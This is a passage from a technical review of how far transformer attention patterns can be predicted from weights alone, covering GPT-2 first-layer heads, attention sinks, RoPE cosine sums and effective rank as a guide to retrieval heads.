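The two brackets contain only weights, so one can compute them once and use them as a new query matrix Ŵ_Q and query bias b̂_Q. The keys work the same way. The only step left in LayerNorm is the division by σ(x), and the model's output is unchanged.

The key bias now drops out. Writing σⱼ for the standard deviation at position j, the score is

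qᵢᵀ (Ŵ_K xⱼ/σⱼ + b̂_K) = qᵢᵀ Ŵ_K xⱼ/σⱼ + qᵢᵀ b̂_K

The last part doesn't contain j, so the softmax ignores it. Expanding the query in the part that is left gives

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ / (σᵢσⱼ) + cᵀ xⱼ / σⱼ, with M = Ŵ_Qᵀ Ŵ_K and c = Ŵ_Kᵀ b̂_Q

The first part compares the query with the key. The second comes from the query bias and depends on the key alone.

### The six terms

Each x is the sum of a token embedding e and a position embedding p. Substituting e + p for x gives the four terms of the earlier expansion, now divided by σᵢσⱼ, and two more terms from the query bias.

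| Term | Formula | Depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token–token | eᵢᵀ M eⱼ / (σᵢσⱼ) | both tokens |
| Position–position | pᵢᵀ M pⱼ / (σᵢσⱼ) | both positions |
| Position–token | pᵢᵀ M eⱼ / (σᵢσⱼ) | query position, key token |
| Token–position | eᵢᵀ M pⱼ / (σᵢσⱼ) | query token, key position |
| Key token | cᵀ eⱼ / σⱼ | key token |
| Key position | cᵀ pⱼ / σⱼ | key position |

The separation isn't exact because σ is computed from the sum of the two embeddings, so even the token–token term changes with position, though usually only slightly. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyses the same 12 heads, puts the scale of the normalisation between 0.15 and 0.175 and treats it as constant. The first position in the text is an important exception.

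### Do the high-scoring pairs occur in real text?

Kamoda and colleagues ranked the vocabulary by the token–token term. For "iens", " sap" ranked first in two heads, 4 and 7 (counting from 0). In head 7, "Al" ranked second, which makes "Aliens", and " al" ranked fifth. In the same head, "Tok" ranked first for "yo" and " Albert" ranked first for " Einstein". For " chloride", " aluminum" ranked first, and " copper", " vinyl", " sodium" and " platinum" were in the top eight.

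Head 1's highest scores are instead for pairs in which the query and key are the same token. It therefore attends from "iens" to "iens", which does not help join the parts of "sapiens".

To go beyond chosen examples, they tested every query token in the vocabulary against word-pair counts from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and averaged the AUROCs for each head. The table lists these averages alongside the LessWrong post's classification, which is based on the heads' position terms and token scores.

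| Head | AUROC | Behaviour according to the post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.88 | joins word pieces |
| 11 | 0.81 | unclear |
| 6 | 0.79 | averages over roughly the last 50 tokens |
| 0 | 0.73 | averages over roughly the last 50 tokens |
| 4 | 0.69 | joins word pieces |
| 3 | 0.63 | joins word pieces |
| 10 | 0.62 | averages, but favours copies of the current token |
| 2 | 0.55 | averages over roughly the last 50 tokens |
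| 8 | 0.44 | averages over roughly the last 50 tokens |
| 1 | 0.40 | attends to nearby copies of the current token |
| 9 | 0.40 | averages over roughly the last 50 tokens |
| 5 | 0.29 | attends to copies of the current token at any distance |

Head 7's 0.88 is high, but " sap" and "iens" match better than most pairs. On average, about 12% of the vocabulary, or 6,000 tokens, still outscores a token that actually precedes the query. Head 7 would therefore usually fail to pick the right token out of the whole vocabulary. In a real text, it chooses only among the tokens present, and its position terms narrow the choice further, to the last few.

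Head 5's AUROC of 0.29 is well below 0.5, so the head tends to give low scores to the tokens that usually precede the query. This fits the post's description, since a word seldom follows itself, but the query token is only one of 50,257 entries, and ranking it first would hardly change the AUROC. The head must therefore rank common predecessors low in general. This may be because a head tuned to find copies also gives high scores to tokens with similar embeddings, and near-synonyms seldom appear next to each other.

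A head's AUROC alone reveals little about its role. In the middle of the table, heads 6 and 0 score higher than heads 3 and 4, yet the post lists only heads 3, 4 and 7 as joining word pieces. This is because heads 3, 4 and 7 attend mainly to the previous five tokens. Heads 6 and 0 spread their attention over about fifty, so a preference for common word pairs has much less effect on which token they attend to most.

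There is a theoretical reason to expect M to contain word-pair statistics. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives approximate formulas for the weights of an attention-only transformer early in training. In these formulas, the QK matrix is at first proportional to a combination of two corpus statistics: how often one token directly follows another, and how often one token appears anywhere before another in the text. The first statistic also appears in the matrix that produces the next-token predictions, where it grows in proportion to the number of training steps. The QK matrix grows with roughly the fourth power of that number, so it starts much smaller.

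The derivation covers a model with one head per layer, in which every layer begins with the same statistics. It makes a value like head 7's unsurprising, but it can't explain why 12 heads that read the same embeddings range from 0.29 to 0.88. Those heads must have specialised later, or from different random starting points.

### Predicting attention from position alone

Kamoda and colleagues could compare the attention predicted from the position terms with recorded attention. The key-position term rises almost steadily along the text. Since a query can attend only to itself and earlier positions, the most recent positions always get the highest values. The effect resembles ALiBi's distance penalty, except that GPT-2 learned it in training. The position–position term rises and falls in waves but also favours nearby keys. When they added the two terms and applied the softmax, the waves almost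 disappeared and most of the predicted attention fell on the nearest keys.

They then took the query at position 500 and averaged its recorded attention over many OpenWebText passages. Both position terms contain σ, which varies with the token, so the prediction used the average σ over the vocabulary. For head 7, the predicted and recorded curves had a similar shape, with most attention on the last few positions. They compared the curves only as plots, without giving a correlation or divergence to measure how close they are.

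The position terms alone did not predict the attention pattern of head 1, which mostly attended to the query's own position. Kamoda and colleagues attribute this to the token–token term, and the sizes of the scores support their explanation. Head 1's position–position term varies by about 40 points over most of the text. GPT-2 divides scores by 8 before the softmax, so this variation can change a key's share of attention by a factor of about 150. The same head's token–token scores run from −47 to 127, and even a 100-point gap within that range can change the share by a factor of about 270,000. The query's own position always holds a copy of the query token, so a head that attends to copies can always attend there.

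Averaging over passages also makes the test easier for a position-only prediction to pass. In any one passage, the tokens shift head 7's attention towards particular keys, but over many passages these shifts partly cancel at each distance, leaving mostly the effect of position. The match for head 7 is therefore evidence about its average behaviour at position 500, and its patterns in individual passages could still be far from the curve.

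### Which terms can be dropped?

Kamoda and colleagues checked each of the six terms separately by subtracting it from the real scores, applying the softmax again, and computing the KL divergence of the altered pattern from the original. If removing a term hardly changes the pattern, that term isn't needed to predict it.

The two mixed terms, position–token and token–position, mattered least. The token–token term, the key-token term and both pure position terms mattered considerably more. A good approximation to first-layer attention in GPT-2 therefore needs those four of the six terms, and a table of token pairs supplies only the token–token term.

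Removing one term at a time can understate the importance of terms that overlap. For example, both position terms favour nearby keys, so when one is removed, the other still provides some of that preference. The test also doesn't show how well the four larger terms would predict attention if both mixed terms were removed.

The key-token term favors certain tokens regardless of the query. Its Spearman correlation with how often a token occurs in OpenWebText is −0.68 in head 7 and −0.31 in head 1, so rarer tokens tend to get higher scores. Rare words usually carry more information than words like "the", which would make favoring them a sensible default for a head that distributes attention over many keys.

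### What the text still has to supply

Even with all the terms in hand, the softmax makes the attention to " sap" depend on the rest of the text. The LessWrong post makes this explicit by turning the sum of terms into a product. Exponentiating a score splits it into a factor for the key's position and a factor for its token. For a fixed query token, the attention to position j is approximately

A(j) = posⱼ f(tⱼ) / Σₖ posₖ f(tₖ)

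Here posⱼ is the attention that position j would get if every token in the text were the same, and f(tⱼ) is the factor for the token actually at that position. Both come from the weights, but the sum in the denominator runs over every token in the text.

That sum varies less when the head spreads its attention more widely. If a head weights m positions equally and the token factors vary independently with variance V, the sum has variance V/m. Averaging over 50 tokens instead of five cuts the variance to a tenth. According to the post, the sum for the averaging heads depends mostly on how far into the text the query is, so a constant measured on one ordinary passage works reasonably well for others. For heads 3, 4 and 7, the sum changes too much from one query to the next for a constant to be useful.

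The post tested this simplification on neurons in the first MLP layer, which receives the heads' output. It treated the averaging heads as a weighted count of recent tokens and used that count to predict when a neuron would respond. For a neuron that responds to religious writing, the prediction followed the general rise and fall of its activation and was usually right about whether it was active, but individual values were off by about 0.5. The main source of error, according to the post, is that the simplification fixed the query token as " the" throughout.

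This approach still needs some text. The post argues that models rely on statistical regularities, such as the stability of this sum, that don't appear in the weights. A few sample passages may be enough to measure these regularities.

### Why the first token gets so much attention

Dividing by σ has a large effect at the first position but changes little elsewhere. Kamoda and colleagues found that the first position embedding has an exceptionally high variance, which makes σ large, while the variance is nearly constant over later positions. The first key's position score is negative before the division, so dividing it by a larger σ brings it closer to zero and thus raises it.

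Suppose two keys have a score of −24 before being divided by σ. If σ is 1 for one key and 3 for the other, their scores become −24 and −8. GPT-2 then divides scores by 8, which leaves a gap of 2, so the key with the larger σ gets about seven times as much attention. An analysis that treats σ as a constant would miss this effect. Kamoda and colleagues describe it as an if-then rule built into LayerNorm, in which the score goes up if the key is the first token.

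Kamoda and colleagues propose that this is how GPT-2 makes the first token an attention sink. At position 500, the key-position term alone still gives the first token a high score, but in some heads, including head 7, the scores of nearby keys have grown so much that the softmax gives the first token almost no attention. The researchers suggest that a head may no longer need a sink when the text is long. They inferred all this from the weights and did not test whether changing the first embedding's variance removes the sink.

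Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, did intervene on the same model, though on layers 4 to 11 of the 12. On 300 passages of 40 tokens, queries in the second half of each passage gave the first position an average of 0.563 of their attention. Replacing the first position embedding with the second reduced this to 0.017. Blanking out the first token's word embedding had almost no effect (0.561), so the attention sink depends on the position and not on the word there.

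Setting the query bias to zero reduced the sink to 0.251. The query bias acts through the same kind of key-only term that Kamoda and colleagues found in the first layer, but the term's size has a different explanation. Ran-Milo and colleagues trace it to the first MLP layer, which turns the first position embedding into a vector with three extremely large entries. Heads in later layers have weights that respond strongly to those entries.

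The two accounts are compatible, since the heads in the first layer read their input before that MLP acts on it. But the interventions don't confirm the LayerNorm account. Swapping the first position embedding for the second changes both its variance and its direction, so the result doesn't establish which one matters in the first layer.

The last of GPT-2's 1,024 position embeddings is also odd, because its variance is unusually low. For a query at that position, the position scores before normalisation are flat and close to zero. Kamoda and colleagues suspect that training barely changed this embedding, because GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens and so never had to predict a 1,025th.

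### Does this carry over to newer models?

Kamoda and colleagues studied one layer of one small model, and they say detokenization probably continues in later layers. Their account of the first layer explains why a head attends to nearby, related tokens, but not how the model switches detokenization off for words that are a single token and don't need joining to anything.

The six-term decomposition depends on two features of GPT-2 that many newer models lack. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no query or key biases, which removes both key-only terms. They also use RoPE, which adds no position embedding to the residual stream, and that removes every other term containing p. What is left is a single term:

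score(i, j) = eᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ R(j − i) W_K eⱼ / (σᵢσⱼ)

The prediction is still exact, because the input to the first layer is now only token embeddings. But the attention score no longer splits into separate token and position terms. A RoPE head has a different QK matrix for each distance, so it also has a different token table for each distance. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so each table would have 23 billion entries. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) shows that applying the rotations to the input vectors instead allows a single fixed M, but those vectors then vary with position.

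In RoPE models that have biases, the key bias no longer cancels in the softmax, because the rotation R(j − i) sits between the query and the key bias and makes their product change with distance. The query and key biases also combine into a term b_Qᵀ R(j − i) b_K, which depends only on distance. In GPT-2 the corresponding term is a constant and has no effect.

That term is important in Qwen2.5. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied heads that attend to a fixed distance back in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. They selected heads that gave, on average, at least a tenth of their attention to one distance between zero and four tokens back. For the first layer, they passed the entire vocabulary through the query and key weights. In the selected heads, the queries or the keys pointed in almost the same direction for every token. In Qwen2.5,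 large biases caused this by outweighing the token's contribution. In Gemma, and less strongly in Llama, the token embeddings share a direction that these heads pick out.

If the queries and keys barely change from token to token, attention can be predicted without knowing the tokens. Cheng and colleagues confirmed this by recording the models' attention on 500 prompts of 6,000 random tokens each. Most of the selected heads, across all layers, kept at least half of their attention to the preferred distance, and many gave that distance more attention than they had on real documents. This result agrees with the one for GPT-2's head 7 and is stronger evidence, because random tokens remove the word pairs instead of averaging over them.

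Several of these heads are in the first layer, where the selection includes eight of Llama's 32 heads for a distance of one token. One head in Llama and one in Gemma pass the threshold at each distance from one to four, a short range similar to that of GPT-2's word-joining heads. Cheng and colleagues excluded distances from 5 to 499 because they judged that token meaning has too much influence there to isolate an effect of position. They did not test whether these first-layer heads also favour common word pairs, so their results extend the GPT-2 findings about position, but not those about tokens, to RoPE models.

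The LayerNorm explanation for the first token's extra attention doesn't apply directly to RoPE models, because they have no first position embedding whose variance could be high. The nearest equivalent would be the rotation that RoPE gives the first key. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* tested this in five models by giving the first key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. The first token kept nearly all of its extra attention, so something other than that key's rotation must cause it in those models.

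## Do weights predict how far back a head looks?

Some heads attend almost entirely to the last few tokens, while others regularly reach back thousands. Predicting this distance is easier than predicting a whole attention pattern, because it doesn't require knowing which tokens the head will attend to. It is also useful in practice, because a model that generates text keeps the key and value vectors of every earlier token in memory, and most of that memory is wasted on a head that never attends beyond the last few hundred. Much of the research on attention distance comes from people trying to save this memory.

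### Measuring distance in recorded attention

Let d = i − j be the distance from the query back to the key. Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026), in *BOSCH*, add up a head's attention weights at each distance over all queries in a set of texts, then divide by the total over all distances:

p(d) = Σᵢ A(i, i − d) / Σᵤ Σᵢ A(i, i − u)

The head's attention mass at distance d is p(d). The sum of p(d) over all distances below 1,024 is the share of attention within a 1,024-token window, and the average attention distance is Σ d p(d). Ghaddar and colleagues also use peak distance, the distance from a chosen query back to its most-attended key.

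These measures can differ greatly when there is an attention sink. Suppose a query at position 10,000 has attention weights of 0.9 on the previous token and 0.1 on the first token of the text. The peak distance is 1, and 90% of the attention is inside the window, but the average distance is about 1,000. An average that includes the sink mostly measures how strong the sink is and how long the text is.

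Text length affects a head's average distance even without a sink. If a head attends equally to every earlier token, its average distance is about a quarter of the length of the text, or 1,000 tokens in a text of 4,000 and 25,000 in a text of 100,000. A head that attends only to the last five tokens has the same average in both. Average distance can therefore be used to compare heads on the same texts, but it means little without the length of the text.

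### Positional kernels

ALiBi is the easiest case because its designers set each head's distance penalty in advance. If all keys matched the query equally well, each step back would multiply the attention weight by e^(−m), where m is the head's slope. In a long text, the average distance would then be 1/(e^m − 1), which is 1.5 tokens at slope 1/2 and about 255 tokens at slope 1/256. Real keys don't match equally well, so recorded distances can differ from these.

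*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) calls this kind of curve a positional kernel, which is the attention pattern a head would have if every token in the text were the same. For ALiBi, applying the softmax to the penalties gives the kernel. The kernel is harder to compute for GPT-2 because LayerNorm prevents a key from splitting exactly into a token part and a position part.

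Gibson separates them approximately in GPT-2's first layer. With LayerNorm's fixed parts folded into W_K, and n for the length of the residual vector, the key at position j is

kⱼ = √n W_K (eⱼ + pⱼ) / |eⱼ + pⱼ| ≈ content(i, j) + position(i, j)

content(i, j) = √n W_K (eⱼ + pᵢ) / |eⱼ + pᵢ|

position(i, j) = √n W_K (pⱼ − pᵢ) / √(|pⱼ|² + C²)

The content part treats the key token as if it were at the query's position i. The position part corrects for the key's actual position j, using a constant C as a typical length for a token embedding. The approximation is exact when j = i and stays accurate for nearby keys, where most first-layer heads put most of their attention. It relies on token and position embeddings being nearly perpendicular in GPT-2, so that the length of their sum depends only on their separate lengths.

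The positional kernel is the softmax of the query's dot products with the position parts:

kernel(i, j) = softmax over j of qᵢᵀ position(i, j) / 8

The query still depends on its token, but Gibson finds that the token only weakly affects the kernel. The kernels tend to keep their shape as the query moves along the text, so one can read them as curves over distance.

The heads' kernels come in three shapes. Local heads have kernels concentrated on nearby positions. Slowly decaying heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) spread their attention broadly, with a gradual preference for recent tokens. Uniform heads have nearly flat kernels over the whole text, but a flat kernel doesn't imply flat attention. Head 5, for example, attends to copies of the current token at any distance. This requires a nearly flat kernel, but in a real text such a head may attend to only one or two tokens.

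Gibson rebuilt the attention patterns of the six slowly decaying heads on 100 random web texts. The total variation distance between the rebuilt and recorded patterns was typically 0.05. This close match confirms that the separation into content and position works. But the rebuilt patterns include the content parts for the actual tokens in each text, so the test doesn't show how well the kernel alone would predict p(d). The kernel should be close to p(d) if the content parts are, on average, equal at every distance. That is plausible for a head that averages over 50 tokens, but less so for one that joins word pieces, because the token just before the query often has the largest content part.

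None of this requires a calibration text, because the kernels come from the weights and rebuilding the pattern for a given text requires only its tokens. Gibson needs one only later, to estimate the softmax's denominator when predicting how the six heads together affect neurons in the first MLP layer. For the neurons that respond to the surrounding text, the heads' predicted contributions had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true ones on 1,000 random texts. The fit was worse on texts with an unusual share of words like "the" and "of". For example, the method consistently underestimated the contributions on a passage from the Bible.

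### With RoPE, the score is a sum of cosines

Gibson leaves out RoPE models because the same query may give one token a higher score than another at even positions and a lower score at odd ones. No single kernel would describe such a head. But once the query and key are known, the effect of distance has a simple form.

RoPE rotates each pair of numbers in a query or key in its own plane. In plane f, let |q_f| and |k_f| be the lengths of the two vectors, and let φ_f be the angle from the key to the query before RoPE rotates either. RoPE turns the query by ω_f i and the key by ω_f j, so the angle between them becomes φ_f + ω_f (i − j). The dot product of two vectors in a plane is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Adding up the planes gives

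score(i, j) = Σ_f |q_f| |k_f| cos(ω_f d + φ_f)

Each plane contributes a wave over distance. Its amplitude is the product of the two lengths, and φ_f determines where its peaks fall. The speeds ω_f are the same for every text and every head. In the original design they are 10,000^(−2f/n), where n is the number of entries in a query and f runs from 0 to n/2 − 1. With 128 entries, the fastest plane turns once in about 6 tokens and the slowest in about 54,000.

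For example, suppose a head uses two planes with speeds 1 and 0.5, both with amplitude 1, and their angles align the query and key at a distance of one token.

| Distance | Speed 1 | Speed 0.5 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.42 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.99 | −0.03 |
| 14 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.88 |

The fast plane alone would score distance 7 almost as high as distance 1, but the slower plane cancels that second peak. At distance 14 both planes are near a peak again, and the head would need a third plane to suppress the combined peak. The amplitudes control how sharp the preference is. If both amplitudes were 10, the softmax would give the previous token about 340 times as much weight as the token at distance 2, but only about three times as much as the token at distance 14.

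Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, found such repeats in some heads of trained models, where they appear as several parallel diagonals in the attention pattern. The gap between diagonals is the period of the plane that contributes most to the score. They confirmed this by changing which plane dominates and the base of 10,000 that sets the planes' rotation speeds.

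The amplitudes and angles depend on the query and key vectors, and therefore on the text. The formula gives a prediction from the weights alone only if those vectors hardly change from token to token, as in the first-layer heads that Cheng and colleagues studied.

### Fast planes and positional heads

RoPE does not by itself make a head prefer nearby tokens. That preference has to come from what the model learned, so one can't assume a head has it without looking at its weights. Su and colleagues argued that RoPE makes attention fall off with distance, but Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) show in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* that this isn't generally true. Although scores do tend to fall with distance when all queries and keys are the same vector of ones, for any query and any distance one can construct a key that scores highest at exactly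 that distance, by choosing φ_f = −ω_f × distance in every plane. And if the entries of the queries and keys are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance.

Barbero and colleagues then examined which planes Gemma 7B uses. They ran the model on ten quotations from Shakespeare and measured the average length of the queries and keys in each of a head's 128 planes. The product of the two lengths is the most that a plane can add to the score. In every layer, the slow planes had the longest vectors on average. The fast planes were most active in the first and last layers. Two of the first layer's 16 heads stood out for their use of fast planes. Head 5 attends to the query's own position, and head 8 attends to the previous token. Barbero and colleagues report that heavy use of the fastest planes was a remarkably consistent sign of this kind of head,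 but they don't count how often the sign was right or wrong.

The cosine formula explains why. A previous-token head must score distance 1 well above distances 0 and 2. In a plane with speed 1, one step away from the peak lowers the cosine by 0.46, so an amplitude of 11 gives a gap of about 5 in the score. In a plane with speed 0.01, the same step lowers the cosine by only 0.00005, so the same gap would need an amplitude of 100,000. Barbero and colleagues also prove that without any position encoding, a head can't reliably attend to the previous token. If the text repeats one token, all the keys are the same, so every position gets the same score. With RoPE, a head can attend to the previous token to any desired precision if its queries equal its keys turned back by one step in every plane.

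Vector lengths alone aren't enough to predict which distance a head attends to. Heads 5 and 8 both use the fast planes but attend to different positions because their angles φ_f differ. A head that uses fast planes can also respond to content. Another Gemma head attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. Barbero and colleagues think this head detects the apostrophe with fast planes and finds the marker with slow ones.

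Yang, Wang and colleagues dispute the claim that diagonal patterns come only from fast planes. They prove that similarity between successive queries and between successive keys is enough, and they show a head in Qwen2.5 with a strong diagonal and average similarities of 0.99 for queries and 0.96 for keys. The two results can be reconciled, because if the queries and keys barely change, the score depends on distance alone, whichever planes the head uses, and high scores will lie along diagonals. Slow planes can produce a broad band in this way, but a diagonal one token wide still needs fast planes or enormous amplitudes.

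The same analysis identifies heads whose attention a distance curve won't predict. When successive queries differ greatly, the scores must also change greatly, and the attention jumps around the text. Yang, Wang and colleagues give retrieval heads as the main example. These heads search the whole text for relevant information, so how far back they look depends on where that information is.

### Predicting the curve from average queries and keys

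*TriAttention* (2026) applies the cosine formula to whole models. It starts from the observation that in most heads, the queries point in roughly the same direction as each other before RoPE rotates them, and the keys do the same among themselves. The paper measures this with R, the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. R is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they point in all directions. In Qwen3-8B, the average R was about 0.98 on mathematics, code and chat, and between 85% and 90% of heads had an R above 0.95.

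If the vectors are nearly constant, one can replace them with their averages. Write q̄_f and k̄_f for a head's average query and key in plane f, and φ̄_f for the angle between them. The predicted score at distance d is

ŝ(d) = Σ_f |q̄_f| |k̄_f| cos(ω_f d + φ̄_f)

This prediction is hybrid rather than static because the averages come from running the model on calibration text, but it needs much less information from the text than a recorded attention pattern does. If a model computes its queries by multiplying the normalised residual vector by W_Q, the average query is W_Q times the average normalised vector. The calibration run then only needs to supply one average vector per layer, and the rest of the prediction comes from the weights.

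To test the curve, the researchers ran Qwen3-8B on a text of about 10,000 tokens. For each query, they computed the Pearson correlation between the real and predicted scores at distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then averaged the correlations over queries. The first head of the first layer had an average correlation of 0.72. The mean over all heads was above 0.5 in each of three models, from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

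The example head turned out to be one of the better ones, even though the researchers chose the first head of the first layer to avoid picking a flattering case. Of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B, 53.5% had a correlation above 0.5, 13.0% were above 0.7 and only 0.8%, or about nine heads, were above 0.9. In GLM-4.7-Flash, which uses a different kind of attention, the corresponding shares were similar at 51.6%, 23.1% and 1.7%.

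A correlation of 0.5 means the curve accounts for about a quarter of the variation in a query's scores. Each correlation uses at most 14 keys, because each distance is double the previous one. Pearson correlation is also the same whether the predicted scores are too flat or too steep. The result therefore shows a real preference for certain distances in many heads, but for most of them the curve wouldn't give an accurate attention pattern.

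Nearly all heads have an R close to 1, yet half of them have a correlation below about 0.5. Both can be true because an R of 0.98 still allows each vector to deviate from the average by about a fifth of its length. If all keys share a large common part, that part may add nearly the same amount to every score, which barely changes the softmax output. The deviations then account for much of the difference between scores.

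The averages seem to depend little on the calibration text. *TriAttention* uses its predictions to decide which tokens a model can delete from memory while solving problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Accuracy was 45.4% after calibration on 50,000 tokens and 45.8% on 960,000. It was 46.2% after calibration on the HTML of Google's home page and 46.7% on chat data, but only 43.3% on code. This evidence is indirect, because the curves could change somewhat without affecting the model's accuracy after deletion.

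Deleting tokens also depends heavily on the cosine formula. In the paper's main comparison, Qwen3-8B solved 57.1% of the AIME 2024 problems with its full memory and 42.1% with at most 2,048 tokens chosen by the full method. Without the cosine part, it solved 18.8%. However, when choosing which tokens to delete, *TriAttention* combines the average query with each token's actual key, so it uses information about the tokens as well as their distance.

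### Effective rank and attention distance

*Autonomy-of-Heads* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish retrieval heads from streaming heads without calibration text, using one number computed from M. Retrieval heads need access to the whole text, while streaming heads need only the sink and the most recent tokens.

The number comes from M's singular values. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each of which compares one direction on the query side with one direction on the key side:

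score(i, j) = Σₖ σₖ (xᵢᵀ aₖ)(bₖᵀ xⱼ)

Here aₖ and bₖ are the two directions and the singular value σₖ is the strength of the match between them. A head with queries of 128 numbers has at most 128 non-zero singular values. Effective rank measures how evenly the total strength is spread among them:

sₖ = σₖ / Σₗ σₗ

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ sₖ log sₖ)

If four singular values are equal, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% of the total and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2. The effective rank depends only on M, so it doesn't matter how training split M between W_Q and W_K. We can compute it without building M, which is a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix in Qwen2.5-7B, because the squared singular values are the eigenvalues of (W_Q W_Qᵀ)(W_K W_Kᵀ), which is 128 × 128.

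Yang, Shang and colleagues expect retrieval heads to have a low effective rank, because a few strong matching directions would let a head find specific content anywhere in the text. In Qwen2.5-7B, they recorded each head's average attention distance on texts of 4,000 to 100,000 tokens. Largely the same heads looked far back at all text lengths, and heads with a lower effective rank tended to look further. They show this overall negative association in a scatter plot but don't give a coefficient in the text.

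An appendix repeats the comparison for Qwen3-8B with better controls. It computes Spearman's rho across the heads of each layer separately, so differences between layers can't produce the result, and it excludes sink tokens when measuring distance. Effective rank was again negatively correlated with average distance, and also with the share of attention going to tokens more than 8,000 positions back. The coefficients again appear only in a plot. Each coefficient is based on just 32 heads, which share eight key matrices, so the values for single layers are uncertain.

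The association is surprising because the formula for effective rank contains nothing about position. Effective rank can be related to distance only indirectly, through the kind of matching that a head does. It leaves out several things that affect distance, including the query and key biases, which matter a lot in Qwen2.5's first layer, and the angles φ_f, which determine where the cosines peak.

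Yang, Shang and colleagues tested a version that includes RoPE. For a given distance, they inserted the rotation between the query and key weights and recomputed the effective rank, then averaged the results over distances up to a chosen maximum. The new ranking of heads had a rank correlation of 0.984 to 0.992 with the old one in three models, for maximum distances from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Leaving out RoPE therefore makes little difference to effective rank. Both rankings come from the weights, so comparing them gives no information about recorded attention. If anything, the correlations confirm that effective rank can't identify a particular distance, since it barely changes when the distance does.

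### What happens when heads lose access to distant tokens

The stronger evidence for effective rank comes from interventions. Yang, Shang and colleagues used the passkey test, in which they hid a short code in a text of 32,000 tokens and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to repeat it. They then restricted more and more heads to the first 128 tokens and the latest 256. Accuracy collapsed quickly when they started with the heads of lowest effective rank, but hardly changed when they started with the highest. A random order gave results in between. This shows that the model relies on the heads with low effective rank to retrieve the code.

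They also tested three models on LongBench, a set of 21 tasks with long inputs, such as answering questions about documents and completing code. Half of the heads in each layer kept access to the whole text, and the other half had the same restriction as before. Heads that share key weights had to be in the same half, so the researchers averaged effective rank over each group. The table gives average scores.

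| Heads with full access | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 48.65 | 39.10 | 37.94 |
| Half with the lowest effective rank | 47.55 | 38.78 | 34.95 |
| Random half | 30.89 | 29.53 | 25.57 |
| Half with the highest effective rank | 23.31 | 21.45 | 23.52 |

The differences are largest where a task depends on finding something far back. On LongBench's artificial retrieval tasks, Llama scored 67.43 with full access, 64.95 with the low-rank half and 8.84 with the high-rank half. On code completion, the scores were 52.79, 54.58 and 47.84, so the choice of heads mattered much less. Choosing heads by effective rank also worked better than DuoAttention, which trains a gate for each head to learn which ones need full access. DuoAttention scored 45.81 on Llama with about the same memory.

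The method works less well on Qwen2.5-7B, the model in the scatter plot. The model's score on the retrieval tasks fell by a third, from 28.51 to 19.11. One reason may be that each layer has only four groups of seven heads. Keeping half means choosing two of the four groups, and a group with a high average may still include a head that retrieval depends on.

Effective rank works, but the reason is less clear. If retrieval heads are the ones with a few dominant matching directions, other measures of dominance should work too. One such measure is stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. On Llama, choosing heads by stable rank gave a LongBench score of only 32.46, hardly better than choosing at random. Two measures of M's overall size did better, with 40.05 for the Frobenius norm (the square root of that same sum of squares) and 39.59 for the largest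 singular value alone.

The two kinds of rank can differ greatly. If one singular value is 10 and 99 others are 1, stable rank is about 2, because squaring makes the largest value count for half the total. Effective rank is about 88, because the small values make up most of the unsquared sum. Yang, Shang and colleagues conclude that the spread of the whole set matters, rather than a single dominant direction. That fits the scores, but it weakens the intuition that retrieval heads have a few strong directions, since effective rank depends so much on the weak ones.

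These interventions test whether the model needs a head to have access to distant tokens in order to do well. They don't measure attention distance, and a head can look far back without that being useful. Ghaddar and colleagues compared the two directly. They restricted heads in Qwen3-8B to a window of 1,024 tokens, starting with those that had the most recorded attention inside that window. With half of the heads restricted, the model's average score on tasks that involve finding facts hidden in long texts fell from 99.1 to 84.4. With three quarters restricted, it fell to 22.6.

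Ghaddar and colleagues compared this with a search that tries combinations of heads and keeps those that preserve the model's accuracy on sample tasks. The search reached 90.3 with half of the heads restricted and 72.7 with three quarters. Recorded distance is therefore a poor guide to which heads can work without distant tokens, at least when many heads are restricted. They attribute this to heads depending on one another, so that restricting some changes how local the others are. In four Qwen3 models, between 26% and 30% of the heads that the search restricted when it had to restrict a quarter of all heads kept full access when it had to restrict half.

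## Do summary numbers from a head's weights reveal its type?

Effective rank depends only on M's singular values, which don't show which query directions a head matches with which key directions. If M is the identity matrix, the head gives high scores to keys that resemble the query. Reversing M's sign gives those keys low scores but leaves the singular values unchanged. To distinguish a previous-token head from an induction head, a summary number has to depend on how M's query directions relate to its key directions.

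Projecting the singular vectors themselves onto the vocabulary gives recognisable word lists for OV matrices and MLP weights but, as Li points out, not for QK matrices. This may be because many heads attend to a position, or to a copy of the current token whatever it is, and no word list describes either. People judged the lists by whether they could see a theme in the words, without using recorded attention. Spectral taxonomies use the whole distribution of squared singular values and group heads whose distributions look alike. One such taxonomy sorts heads in the Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 families without running the models, but does not show whether heads in the same group attend alike.

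### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

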